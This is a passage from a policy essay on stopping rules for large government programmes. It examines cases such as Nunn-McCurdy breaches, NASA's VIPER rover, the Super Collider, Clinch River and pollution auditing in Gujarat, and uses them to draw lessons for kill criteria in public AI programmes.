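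Other figures are lower. POGO gives growth of 81 per cent, which would mean about $141 billion. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, cites an estimate of more than $129 billion, up by nearly $35 billion, or about 37 per cent, from a higher starting point. If the number of missiles stayed the same, all three figures are well above the 25 per cent threshold.

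In July 2024 the Pentagon decided that Sentinel was too important to cancel, but it withdrew the approval for full development that it had given in 2020 and told the Air Force to restructure the programme. The restructuring has taken more than two years. In October 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reported that the revised plan might require the Air Force to buy land. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* noted that new cost figures were not yet ready. Renewed approval for development was close on 5 December, according to *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026).

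The breach changed the programme considerably but did not threaten its existence. Continuing may be right, since the old missiles are well past their expected life and the United States has no replacement ready. But a critical breach is also the only event that allows the Pentagon to revise a programme's original estimate. If the new baseline were $141 billion, Sentinel's next critical breach would come at about $176 billion, more than twice the first estimate. A programme that is certified after a breach therefore has more room to grow, and managers who expect certification have a soft budget constraint.

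A programme that isn't stopped when it should be can continue for years. OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, had a critical breach in 2016, but the Pentagon certified it to continue. The Space Force ended it in April 2026, after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion. GAO reports that the Space Force had little confidence that OCX would deliver enough in time.

### NASA's 30 per cent rule and the VIPER rover

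Under NASA's rule, Congress grants the waiver. As GAO's *NASA* (2026) explains, the agency must report to Congress if a programme's development cost is likely to grow by 15 per cent or more, or if a milestone is likely to slip by six months. If cost growth exceeds 30 per cent, NASA must stop spending on the programme after a set period unless Congress reauthorises it. The law sets this period at 18 months from NASA's report and counts a later budget line for the programme as authorisation, so Congress can grant the waiver without voting separately on whether the programme should continue.

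VIPER, a rover designed to look for ice at the Moon's south pole, exceeded the 30 per cent threshold for cost growth in 2024. NASA had announced it in 2019 at $250 million, according to AEI's *NASA Cancels the VIPER Project, Reiterating the Need for Project Oversight*, but the rule measures growth from NASA's later formal commitment. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Provides More Details to Congress about VIPER Decision* gives that commitment as $433.5 million, for a landing in 2023. The cost rose to $505.4 million when the landing slipped to 2024, and to $609.6 million when it slipped to 2025. This 41 per cent increase over the commitment automatically triggered a termination review.

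Much of the growth had little to do with the rover. NASA had postponed the mission by a year to pay for extra tests on Griffin, the lander that a company called Astrobotic was building to carry it. Supply problems then delayed VIPER's assembly, and Griffin fell further behind schedule.

At the review in June 2024, NASA doubted that either vehicle would be ready by September 2025. It later gave Congress three estimates of how continuing would have affected its other commercial deliveries to the Moon. SpaceNews obtained the estimates through a freedom of information request.

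| Way of continuing | Further cost | Effect on other deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Griffin in September 2025 | $104 million for the rover, $20 million of it already allocated, and $20 million for the lander | One cancelled, one delayed by a year |
| Griffin in September 2026 | An additional $50 million for the rover and $40 million for the lander | Two cancelled, two delayed by a year |
| A different lander, after 2026 | $350 million to $550 million in total | Four cancelled, three or four delayed by two years |

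On 17 July 2024, NASA announced that it would cancel its VIPER lunar rover, on which it had already spent $450 million. It expected the cancellation to save $84 million. It would still pay Astrobotic the full $323 million to land its Griffin lander on the Moon without the rover, partly to learn whether the lander worked.

VIPER then passed its vibration, acoustic and thermal vacuum tests. Scientists protested that no other planned mission would collect the same data, and the House science committee's leaders from both parties sent NASA 17 questions. The agency invited others to take over the rover at their own expense, but cancelled its final call for proposals on 7 May 2025, as Scientific American's *Remember VIPER, NASA’s Off-Again, On-Again Lunar Rover* reports.

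Later in 2025, NASA revived the mission with a contract worth up to $190 million for another company, Blue Origin, to deliver VIPER by late 2027. Under a sensible gate in the contract, Blue Origin first designs the equipment for carrying and unloading the rover, and NASA decides whether to buy the delivery only after a lander of the same type has made its first flight. After Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded, NASA looked for another way to launch that first lander, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin’s moon landers* (2026). However, Xinhua's *美航空航天局公布月球车最新研发进展及任务规划* (2026) reported from NASA's October 2026 update on its rovers (NASA, 2026) that VIPER was fully assembled, in final tests and still due on the Moon in 2027.

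The evidence on whether the cancellation was a wrongful stop is mixed. NASA's concerns about the lander were justified, though its concerns about the rover were not. Griffin was still waiting for environmental tests in June 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *Astrobotic showcases Griffin-1 lander ahead of environmental testing in California* (2026), so continuing would have cost far more than $84 million. But most of the rover's cost was already sunk, and NASA has since decided that the data are worth up to $190 million more. A rule based on total cost growth could not distinguish a rover that didn't work from a good rover without transport. The rule was useful as a reason to hold a review, but it would have been a poor basis for an automatic stop.

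The rule also did not fully take effect. In October 2024, three months after announcing that it would cancel VIPER, NASA told Congress that it had not begun to shut the project down. In effect, VIPER was paused for a long time with no set condition for restarting it.

NASA's 30 per cent rule also cannot apply until a project has an official cost and schedule baseline. Mobile Launcher 2, a launch tower for a larger Moon rocket, had no baseline for the first five years of its contract. According to the NASA inspector general's report *NASA’s Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026), the contract grew from $383 million to almost $1.6 billion. NASA set the baseline only in June 2024, at $1.8 billion for the whole project. NASA stopped the project in February 2026, when it changed its Moon plans to follow a new presidential policy. A public AI programme that redefines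 its goals every year could similarly lack a baseline and so escape a cost rule.

### ARPA-E: ending projects inside a programme

ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, has stopping rules for its programmes and projects. By law, its director must use technical milestones to assess programmes and must end those that are not achieving their goals. Programme managers can recommend restructuring or ending individual projects. They normally serve three-year terms, so many will leave before a long project ends and have less career incentive to defend it.

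GAO found similar practices at leading companies, which recheck the case for each product at least every six months and hold back the largest sums until they have shown that a basic design works. In both places, a manager who ends a weak project can usually spend the money on a better one.

Nobody has that incentive at the level of the whole agency. ARPA-E has no milestone that would close ARPA-E itself. President Trump's first administration repeatedly proposed abolishing it, and Congress kept funding it. Neither side needed a technical test to settle the dispute. The go/no-go decisions for Genesis Mission projects resemble ARPA-E's milestones, and they will be just as little help in deciding whether Genesis itself should end.

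### Base closures and sunset laws

Two other American rules reverse the default without using a cost threshold. One closes military bases and the other closes state agencies.

Between 1977 and 1988 the Pentagon closed no major base in the United States, because members of Congress protected the bases in their own districts. Congress then changed the procedure. Under the version it adopted in 1990, the Pentagon drew up a list of closures using published criteria, and an independent commission held hearings and could amend the list. The President had to accept or reject the list as a whole. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the entire list within 45 days.

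Congress never blocked a list. The four rounds between 1988 and 1995 closed 97 major bases, and a fifth in 2005 closed more than 20. A member who wanted to save one base had to persuade a majority to reject the whole list, and most members had no base on it. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against stopping the closures. The commission had removed a submarine base in Connecticut and a shipyard in Maine from that year's list because it thought listing them was a mistake.

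The Pentagon wanted the closures because it could use the savings elsewhere, and few kill criteria will have that advantage. Closures also don't guarantee savings. The one-off cost of the 2005 round rose from an expected $21 billion to about $35 billion. In the following decade, Congress turned down several requests for another round.

Sunset laws have a much weaker record, although their default looks just as strict. Under such a law, a state agency closes on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states followed within a few years. Many later repealed or suspended theirs, often because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies.

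Texas has kept its sunset law since 1977. A commission made up mostly of legislators reviews each agency, usually every 12 years, and recommends whether to renew it. The state has abolished several dozen agencies this way and merged a similar number into others. In 2009, the legislature let the state's Residential Construction Commission lapse. But most agencies survive, often with changes to how they work, so the law has probably done more to reform agencies than to end them.

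A default to stop can also give power to people who don't care about the review. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board and four smaller licensing boards came close to expiring, although nobody seriously wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors. The lieutenant governor, who presides over the state senate, held back the renewal bill to force a special session on unrelated legislation, including a bill on the use of public toilets. The legislature renewed the boards at that session. If a valuable AI programme needed a new vote to survive, a small group could threaten it in the same way.

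### Why some rules fire

| Rule | If nobody acts | Who can prevent the stop | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn-McCurdy Act, critical breach | The programme ends | The Secretary of Defense | Three cancellations after 24 breaches, 2007 to 2015 |
| NASA's 30 per cent rule | Spending stops after 18 months | Congress, through the ordinary budget | VIPER cancelled, then revived |
| Base closure rounds | Every base on the list closes | The President or Congress, by rejecting the whole list | All five lists took effect |
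| Texas sunset law | The agency ends | The legislature, one agency at a time | Most agencies survive |

All four rules stop things by default, so the default can't explain why their records differ so much. A better explanation is how hard each rule is to waive. A Secretary of Defense can save a weapon with a signature, and a legislature can save an agency with a bill that few people oppose, but saving a base meant overturning a list that most of Congress was content to accept.

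POGO proposes that Congress should have to approve any weapons programme that continues after a critical breach, which would at least take the waiver away from the programme's sponsor. But NASA's rule already relies on Congress, and members with a contractor in their district may be no stricter than the Pentagon. It would probably help more to give a say in the decision to people whose projects would lose funding because of the waiver. VIPER was vulnerable because NASA could name the other Moon deliveries that would lose funding to it. A Secretary of Defense must certify that Sentinel matters more than the programmes losing money to it, but can take that money from a far larger budget. A termination clause for an AI programme could require any waiver to name the projects that will lose funds, and let their managers reply in public before it takes effect.

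The baseline matters almost as much. It has to be set before the first large payment, and a waiver should not replace it. Otherwise a programme can have repeated breaches, each measured from a higher figure. Limiting a programme to one waiver would be a simple remedy, although a later legislature could usually change the limit.

A stopping rule doesn't provide an alternative to the programme, and a government without an alternative will find it hard to stop. The Space Force could end OCX because it could improve the existing control system, though it gave up some of the newer satellites' most advanced capabilities. The Air Force's only fallback for Sentinel is to keep very old missiles in service. A government that puts all its AI research into a single project will be in the Air Force's position, and it will have good reasons to sign the waiver.

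## What gets large science programmes cancelled?

Most large science programmes have no written stopping rule. They continue until a legislature or minister withdraws their funding, which can happen without anyone showing that the programme has missed a target. These decisions seem to follow performance only loosely. If they followed it closely, kill criteria would add little.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

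The Super Collider was a planned 87-kilometre underground ring south of Dallas that would collide protons at more than 20 times the energy of the most powerful American collider. Physicists hoped it would reveal the Higgs boson, a predicted particle that would help explain why other particles have mass.

In 1987 the Department of Energy told Congress that the collider would cost $5.3 billion and be ready in 1996. By January 1991 the official estimate was $8.25 billion and the completion date was 1999. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that an internal estimate had reached $11.8 billion the previous autumn. *Federal Research* (Rezendes, 1993), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, also put the total above $11 billion. The official figure left out $1.2 billion, including $543 million for the detectors, which the machine needed to record collisions. President Clinton's first budget then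 spread construction over three more years, which lowered the yearly cost but added at least $1.6 billion to the total.

A cost criterion would have been hard to apply because nobody had a reliable figure. The contractor, an association of research universities, did not produce its first monthly report from the required cost system until December 1992, and the reports were still inaccurate the following June. When the department asked for a revised plan, it told the laboratory to assume that the project would get all the money it needed after 1998. As Rezendes pointed out, a plan based on that assumption was bound to show that the project could be finished.

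Support for the collider in the House of Representatives fell quickly. Members voted 331 to 92 for construction in 1989, according to Riordan (2016), a historian of the project. Kevles's *Good-bye to the SSC* reports that the House then voted to end it, by 232 to 181 in June 1992 and by 280 to 150 in June 1993, and that the Senate rescued it both times.

By October the collider's funding was part of a large energy and water bill. Supporters tried to avoid a direct vote on the collider, as AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993) describes, but lost 264 to 159. The House then voted 282 to 143 for termination, and two days later the Senate's negotiators conceded. The collider was one-fifth complete and had cost $2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Pulls the Plug on Super Collider* (1993). The $640 million Clinton had requested for another year of construction went towards shutting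 it down.

Eighteen months earlier, GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) had predicted that the collider's funding would become more secure as the investment grew, even if costs rose and other countries failed to contribute. Both happened, but Congress stopped paying. The experiments on sunk costs suggest one possible reason. Willingness to continue a project seems to depend on how close it is to completion as well as on the money already spent, and the collider was far from complete.

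Historians and officials disagree about the main cause of the collider's cancellation. Kevles emphasises the end of the Cold War, which removed the link between physics and national security, and contracts that went mostly to five states. He gives less weight to the 113 new members elected in 1992 to cut spending, whom many people blamed, noting that the other members also voted to end the collider, by 200 to 111. The Office of Technology Assessment's *International Partnerships in Large Science Projects* (1995) calls the lack of foreign support a principal factor. The United States wanted $1.7 billion from abroad but had received about $15 million by December 1992, partly because it had looked for partners only after making the main design decisions.

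Riordan concludes that the Superconducting Super Collider was too large for one country. Clinton's advisers opposed a letter asking Japan for $1 billion, because it might suggest that the collider mattered more than Japanese aid to Russia. Physicists in other fields also testified against the collider. A 1990 budget law had capped spending, so they expected the collider's overruns to come out of their own research funding.

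These explanations are compatible, and cost overruns play a part in most of them. It is harder to say whether Congress was right to cancel the Texan collider. The European laboratory CERN found the Higgs boson in 2012 with a smaller machine, the Large Hadron Collider, running at about half its design energy. Riordan argues that a collider half the size of the Texan one, or an extension of an existing laboratory, would probably have survived and found the particle sooner. If so, the aim was sound but the plan was too big. In 1990 a panel of physicists could have recommended a slightly smaller machine, but it unanimously chose the full size.

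### The space station

The day before the June 1993 vote on the collider, the House came within one vote of ending the space station.

| | Super Collider | Space station |
|---|---|---|
| First official estimate | $5.3 billion (1987) | $8 billion (1984) |
| Estimate in 1993 | More than $11 billion | $31.3 billion (NASA) or $43 billion (GAO), before a redesign |
| Money already provided | About $1.6 billion | About $9 billion |
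| Main contracts | Mostly in five states | Spread more widely |
| Foreign partners | About $15 million received | Canada, Japan and Europe planned about $7 billion of equipment |
| House vote to end it | 280 for, 150 against | 215 for, 216 against |

The table exaggerates the station's cost growth, because the first estimate was in 1984 dollars and covered less of the programme. GAO's *Space Station* removes inflation and finds a rise from $8 billion to $12.3 billion (54 per cent) by the 1991 budget year, while the station's planned capabilities shrank. The collider's official estimate rose by 56 per cent between 1987 and 1991, including inflation. Neither project was clearly doing better, but the station was certainly the larger commitment, since GAO's *Space Station* (1993) projected that it would need at least another $78 billion by 2027.

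The station even missed an explicit cost target. In February 1993 Clinton ordered NASA to cut the station's five-year cost from $14.4 billion to at most $9 billion. NASA's cheapest design was still above the limit, and Clinton chose to go ahead anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993). The programme failed a progress criterion and the President waived it, with no rule imposing a consequence on him for doing so.

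Handberg (2001), in *Congress, Constituency, And Jobs*, argues that NASA saved the station by spreading contracts around the country, while members of Congress saw the collider as a Texan project. This explains some of the difference. Members from Alabama, Florida and Texas, where much of the work was done, supported the station almost unanimously. But two of the three main contractors had their plants in California, and 18 of the state's 52 members still voted to end the station. One of the 18 said many of the station's workers lived in his district.

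The White House also worked much harder for the station. NASA's administrator made more than 100 calls to undecided members in the 36 hours before the vote, and Vice President Gore went to the Capitol to persuade others. Russia joined the project later, so its entry cannot explain the result, but it probably helps explain why the station survived by 278 to 155 the following year, as AIP (1994) reported. By then the station was part of foreign policy, meant to support Russian reform and discourage Russia from selling missile technology.

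The station's one-vote margin is weak evidence for any theory of why programmes survive. If one member had changed sides, the station would have lost the vote, and historians might now describe its cancellation as inevitable. Comparing the two projects gives better evidence against the theory that poor performance alone explains cancellation. Both were overrunning and faced the same House in the same week, but one lost by 130 votes and the other survived by one.

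The cost of CERN's Large Hadron Collider also overran, rising from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009, but the project did not depend on a yearly vote in one parliament. More than 20 countries had committed money, and a council representing the member states' ministries dealt with the overruns. An AI programme with the same structure would be much safer from a hostile government, but its foreign commitments would also make it harder to cancel if it deserved to be cancelled.

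### Clinch River and the technology pork barrel

Congress kept paying for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor in Tennessee for eight years after the reasons for building it had disappeared. A breeder reactor makes more plutonium fuel than it consumes. Planners in the 1960s wanted one because they expected electricity use to grow fast, uranium to run short and conventional reactors to multiply. The economist Linda Cohen told Michaud in an interview, *LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that all three expectations had failed by 1975.

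The President and Congress disagreed about the project for much of that time. President Carter tried to end it from 1977, but Congress refused. GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979) lists his reasons, which included the spread of nuclear weapons, the falling need for breeders, and the project's cost and outdated design. President Reagan supported the reactor, but by 1982 the House wanted to stop it. That year the Senate voted 49 to 48 to restore its funding.

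Meanwhile the project's cost had risen from the authorised $699 million to an estimated $3.6 billion. GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) found that this estimate left out the plutonium needed to fuel the reactor. The department also claimed that Clinch River would earn more than $8 billion over 25 years, but GAO calculated that less optimistic assumptions could cut this forecast by as much as $3.6 billion. GAO added that costs and revenues should not dominate a decision about a research project. That is reasonable for research in general, but it hardly helps the department's case, because the department had used a revenue forecast to defend the project.

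The reactor also shows the problem with looking only at the remaining cost. At the end of 1980 the government had spent about $1 billion and needed $2.2 billion more, according to GAO. By September 1983 it had spent $1.66 billion, and GAO's *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) put the remaining cost at $2.5 billion. The remaining cost had risen by $300 million even though the government had spent about $660 million more. Inflation may account for part of the rise, but a progress criterion could at least have required the remaining cost to fall.

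Industry had little reason to object to the overruns. Its contribution had been capped in 1972 at $257 million, according to the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River*, so taxpayers would cover any costs above the plan. In 1983 the department proposed that private investors put up $1 billion of the remaining cost. *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor*, by the environmental campaign group League of Conservation Voters, argued that government guarantees and tax breaks would leave the public paying for nearly all of it. The Senate rejected the funding by 56 votes to 40 on 26 October 1983. As with the collider ten years later, opponents came from both left and right.

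*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) examined six federal programmes intended to produce commercial technology, including Clinch River, the space shuttle and synthetic fuels. In an interview, Cohen judged only the communications satellite programme worthwhile on a cost-benefit basis, and called the solar power programme a technical success. Cohen considered the other four failures because the government continued them unchanged after learning that they probably would not work, not because they lost money.

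A project's political support depends partly on its size. A small research programme has few contractors and few supporters in Congress, so its managers cannot rely on it lasting, whereas a demonstration plant has subcontractors all over the country. Researchers therefore have a reason to build something large before the research is ready, and Cohen says that a big enough project "becomes a monster in its own right". Its political support then peaks during construction, when cost problems also tend to emerge. At Clinch River, the overruns took money from smaller research on breeder reactors, so the country got neither a useful reactor nor the knowledge to build a better one later.

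Six programmes are too few to establish a general law. The collider was cancelled despite having contracts in most states, but the argument does not predict that large projects always survive. Cohen also describes how federal money for alternative energy collapsed when the oil price fell and voters lost interest. Support that depends on contracts and public attention can continue after the case for a programme has weakened, or end while the case is still strong. A state AI programme founded during a race with China, with data centres in many districts, would have support from both sources and could lose either.

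### How often do governments end things?

Political scientists have reached very different figures for how often government organisations end. Herbert Kaufman, in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), listed 175 organisations that existed inside US federal departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85 per cent, were still there in 1973. David Lewis, in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), found that 62 per cent of the federal agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997.

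Much of the gap comes from differences in method. Kaufman started with organisations that were alive in 1923, many of which had already survived their riskiest years. An agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1940 would not have appeared in his sample. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, including some that presidents had set up without a law and could easily abolish. The two also differed on where reorganising an agency becomes ending it, and a reorganised agency may keep most of its staff and work. For setting a kill criterion, Kaufman's figure probably understates how often agencies are stopped, and Lewis's probably overstates it.

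Lewis's result about timing matters more here. Agencies were at greater risk when their political opponents gained power. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell similarly found that federal spending programmes were more likely to be cut or ended as the party balance in Congress moved away from that of the Congress that had created them. These studies do not measure how well each agency or programme was working, so they do not show how many of the endings were deserved.

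The administration of George W. Bush tried to measure performance by scoring about 1,000 federal programmes. Gilmour and Lewis found that programmes with better scores tended to get somewhat better treatment in the President's budget proposals. Congress, which sets the actual budgets, largely ignored the scores.

### Cancellation after a change of government

In October 2023 Britain's Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of an exascale computer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. An independent review had recommended such a machine, and the government expected to spend £800 million on it. Labour won the election of July 2024 and shelved the project four weeks later, together with £500 million for AI computing. Ministers said their predecessors had promised the money without budgeting for it. The University of Edinburgh had already spent about £31 million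 on a building for the computer. In June 2025 the Labour government promised up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

Ministers did not claim that the project had failed a test, and it was too early for one. They may have been right about the budget, but they decided on a ten-figure package in a month and reversed most of that decision within a year, so the researchers lost that time.

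The United States has ended awards on a much larger scale since 2025. In October of that year the Department of Energy announced that it was terminating 321 awards worth about $7.5 billion. *DOE’s Grant Terminations and the Role of the Government in Energy R&D*, an opinion article in the conservative, free-market C3 News Magazine, reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the projects had missed milestones, would not be economically viable and would lose taxpayers' money. The article largely supports the cuts, arguing that many awards subsidised mature industries instead of research, but it too notes that the department had not given detailed reasons for individual terminations.

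In January 2026 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that the department had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection when it ended seven of the awards. The government had conceded that it chose which awards to end largely by whether the recipient's state had voted for Trump in 2024. The ruling does not show that the projects were good, and some may well have missed their milestones, but the department did not choose them on that basis.

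Other recipients have found it hard to get their awards back. In June 2025 a district court ruled that the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, had ended hundreds of grants illegally. In August the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the part of the ruling that restored the grants, because such claims probably belong in a court that handles contract disputes. That court can award money but generally cannot order an agency to resume a project, and a team's staff may have left by the time it wins damages.

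NASA is a contested example of the harm. In April 2026, Democrats on the House Science Committee published a staff report that accuses the agency of carrying out the President's proposed cuts before Congress had voted on them. The report is partisan, though it quotes internal emails. It says NASA cancelled a project to test electric aircraft engines in May 2025, on the day the full budget proposal appeared. Congress funded the project in January 2026 and NASA revived it, but one of the two aircraft will no longer fly.

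The report's account of AXIS, a proposed X-ray telescope, is more troubling for anyone writing kill criteria. After the budget proposal, managers reportedly restricted the team's money and moved most of its engineers to other work. The team then submitted a plan that exceeded the cost and schedule limits, and NASA rejected it. If the account is right, a political decision was recorded as a technical failure. Something similar happened to the collider in 1993, when slower funding raised the total cost and its opponents could cite the higher figure.

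### What published criteria could change

Clinch River needed a kill criterion that tested the reasons for building it. The founding law could have stated the forecasts for growth in electricity use and the price of uranium, and required a termination review if either proved far too high. Similarly, a government that builds a national AI model because it believes no company will supply one on acceptable terms can write that belief down and set a date for checking it.

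Such a criterion would have given opponents an official finding in about 1975, but not a majority. Carter had good arguments against the reactor and was President, yet he still could not end it. Programmes already stop by default unless Congress votes them money each year, but that money is usually part of a bill that members want for other reasons. The collider ended when its opponents forced a vote on it alone. A kill criterion could require a separate vote of this kind once a programme misses its threshold. Requiring one every year would be risky, as the station's narrow survival suggests.

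Kill criteria offer less protection against a hostile government. A newly elected government is entitled to prefer hospitals to supercomputers, and no founding document should prevent that. But published criteria can make it harder to present a change of priorities as a programme's failure. If the Department of Energy had published the milestone record of every award, anyone could have checked whether the terminated projects were the ones that had missed their milestones. The record would have to include the projects it kept, because most large projects miss something and a government could otherwise enforce the criteria only against projects it disliked.

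Budget cuts by the funder need a separate rule. A founding document can state the yearly budget its thresholds depend on, and require a reviewer to adjust them if the government pays less. Only recorded cuts should count, because otherwise managers could blame the budget for any delay.

These protections depend on rules that a government can change. Current US rules let an agency end an award only on limited grounds, such as breach of its terms or lack of satisfactory progress. In 2026 the White House budget office proposed to let agencies end awards that no longer serve their priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination". The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Comment RE*, which opposes the proposal, says that an agency would have to give only a brief summary of its reasons, and that recipients could not appeal terminations based on priorities. It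 asks for a factual finding, 90 days' notice and a right of appeal. If the proposal is adopted, a later administration could end Genesis Mission awards even when the teams had done well at their go/no-go reviews.

Criteria also need people to apply them. The department's Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations had committed over $18 billion to about 100 projects by November 2025, with 35 of them marked for termination. It had designed a system of phases, with independent assessments at the main decision points. But between January and June 2025 the office shrank from 285 staff to about 40 and lost all its independent assessors, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026). Another office, which had lost about 60 per cent of its own staff, agreed to take over the assessments. GAO considers in-depth reviews unlikely, so the department may struggle to identify which of the remaining projects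 should stop.

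## Who should carry out the review?

A review office with plenty of staff can still be captured without anyone taking a bribe. In the hospital AI example, the ministry asked the programme's own scientific board whether the model had failed. Suppose it appoints five outside experts instead. The programme's director suggests their names, so nobody known for harsh reports is on the list, and the programme pays their fees. They work from the test results the programme sends them. Two hope to run projects in the next phase. All five have built their careers on the same kind of AI and sincerely expect it to work. The ministry would like to replace one, but only about 20 people in the country know enough, and most have worked with the team.

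Some of these problems have simple remedies. Another body can choose the experts and pay them from a fund the programme does not control. A law can give them the right to collect their own data, and a waiting period can stop them from taking jobs with the programme straight after the review.

A shared belief in the programme is harder to deal with than a conflict of interest, because experts who gain nothing from the programme have nothing to declare. The physicists who unanimously recommended the full-size Super Collider may simply have been too optimistic. Every remedy is harder to apply when the pool of experts is small, since excluding everyone with a tie to the programme may leave nobody competent to review it.

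Governments often give the same body or official roles that they could separate. Agencies that fund dangerous pathogen research have also reviewed its risks. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary US scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced AI models before release. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency helps to set the scheme's secret benchmarks and has the final say on which models meet them.

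### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best causal evidence on appointing and paying reviewers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to commission a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the system for auditing factories' pollution was largely corrupt. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but Duflo and colleagues put the true figure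 at 59 per cent.

Working with the state regulator, they randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
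- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the pollution limit. The new system made such false readings 80 per cent less likely. Pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's work under each system, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

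The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. They probably depend on one another. A randomly chosen auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked the work, and even with checks, an auditor who needs the plant's business next year benefits from a reputation for leniency. The factories presumably cut their pollution because the regulator punishes the worst polluters harshly, and honest reports would have had less effect if nobody had acted on them.

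Central payment is the easiest part to copy for AI. Random assignment is harder because it needs a large pool. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms took part, but only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models. A government could at least draw a panel by lot from a list of qualified individuals that the programme did not help compile.

Repeat checks work for results that a second team can measure again, such as test scores. Suppose a programme submits 100 results, ten of them false, and another laboratory repeats 20 chosen at random. That laboratory has about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one false result. But nobody can recheck an opinion that the next version looks promising, or that a safety case is convincing, because there is no correct measurement to compare it with. Trying to pay for accuracy by rewarding experts who agree with a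 second panel would do harm, because they would learn to write whatever most experts believe. A review should therefore keep measurements separate from opinions, so that another team can at least check the measurements.

### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility is a stadium-sized laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It fires 192 beams at a tiny capsule of fuel to make atomic nuclei fuse. The aim was ignition, in which the fuel releases more energy than the laser delivers. The Department of Energy wanted the facility mainly for studying nuclear weapons without exploding them.

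In 1997 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued over a National Academy of Sciences panel that was reviewing the project for the department. The group argued that the panel broke a US law requiring federal advisory committees to have balanced membership and generally to meet in public. A federal judge barred the department from relying on the panel's report, though an appeals court said the following year that such a ban should be a last resort. Congress meanwhile exempted the Academy from most of the law, but the Academy must publish the names of proposed panel members, invite comments on them and disclose any conflicts of interest that it cannot avoid.

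The laboratory also had its own advisory council of leading laser experts. GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000) found that the laboratory's senior laser manager had chosen the members, written the council's charter and replied personally to its reports. Some members described themselves as "friendly advisers". They gave valuable technical advice, but for many months they did not know that the project was over budget and behind schedule.

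Congress asked for independent reviews, so the department hired an outside contractor in early 1999. It gave the contractor too little time for a detailed review and told it not to examine the supporting research, which was vital to the project. The laboratory had known about the problems for months when its project manager and a department manager edited the draft before it went to Congress. Some of their changes played down the remaining risks.

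| Date | Inside the laboratory | Outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| November and December 1998 | An engineer reports an overrun of $100 million to $400 million and a delay of 12 to 18 months | The project manager says the project is on cost and schedule |
| February to mid-March 1999 | About two dozen senior officials agree with the engineer | The laboratory's director tells congressional committees that the project is on budget |
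| Late March 1999 | The engineer warns that the project needs $300 million more | The contractor calls it "by far the best managed" US government project it has reviewed |
| June 1999 | The laboratory's director learns how large the problems are | Two days later, the Energy Secretary declares the project on cost and schedule |

The council had experts who were not independent. The contractor was nominally independent but did not have the information. Neither warned Congress.

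The original plan was to spend $2.1 billion and finish in 2002. By June 2000 the department expected to spend $3.3 billion and finish in 2008. GAO put the cost at $3.9 billion because the department had left out work such as designing the fuel target. Officials admitted they had known the first budget was too low but had accepted it because they thought Congress would not pay for a realistic one.

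In September 1999 congressional negotiators set something close to a kill criterion. The department had to present a new cost and schedule plan by 1 June 2000 or prepare a plan for terminating the project. On that date it presented "interim" figures with few details and no termination plan, and promised a final version in September. AIP reported that House appropriators called this an inadequate basis for more money and reserved judgement until the final version arrived. Congress then kept funding the project. The criterion had a date and a consequence, but nobody had defined what counted as a plan, so the department that had to produce one could decide for itself that interim figures were enough.

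The laboratory finished the laser in 2009 and aimed to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012. Its computer simulations had predicted success, but the experiments fell far short. The government kept the laser running, partly because it was useful for weapons research even without ignition. In 2016 a government review questioned whether the laser could ever reach ignition in its existing form. The laser reached ignition on 5 December 2022, when it delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15. It had drawn about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid to do so.

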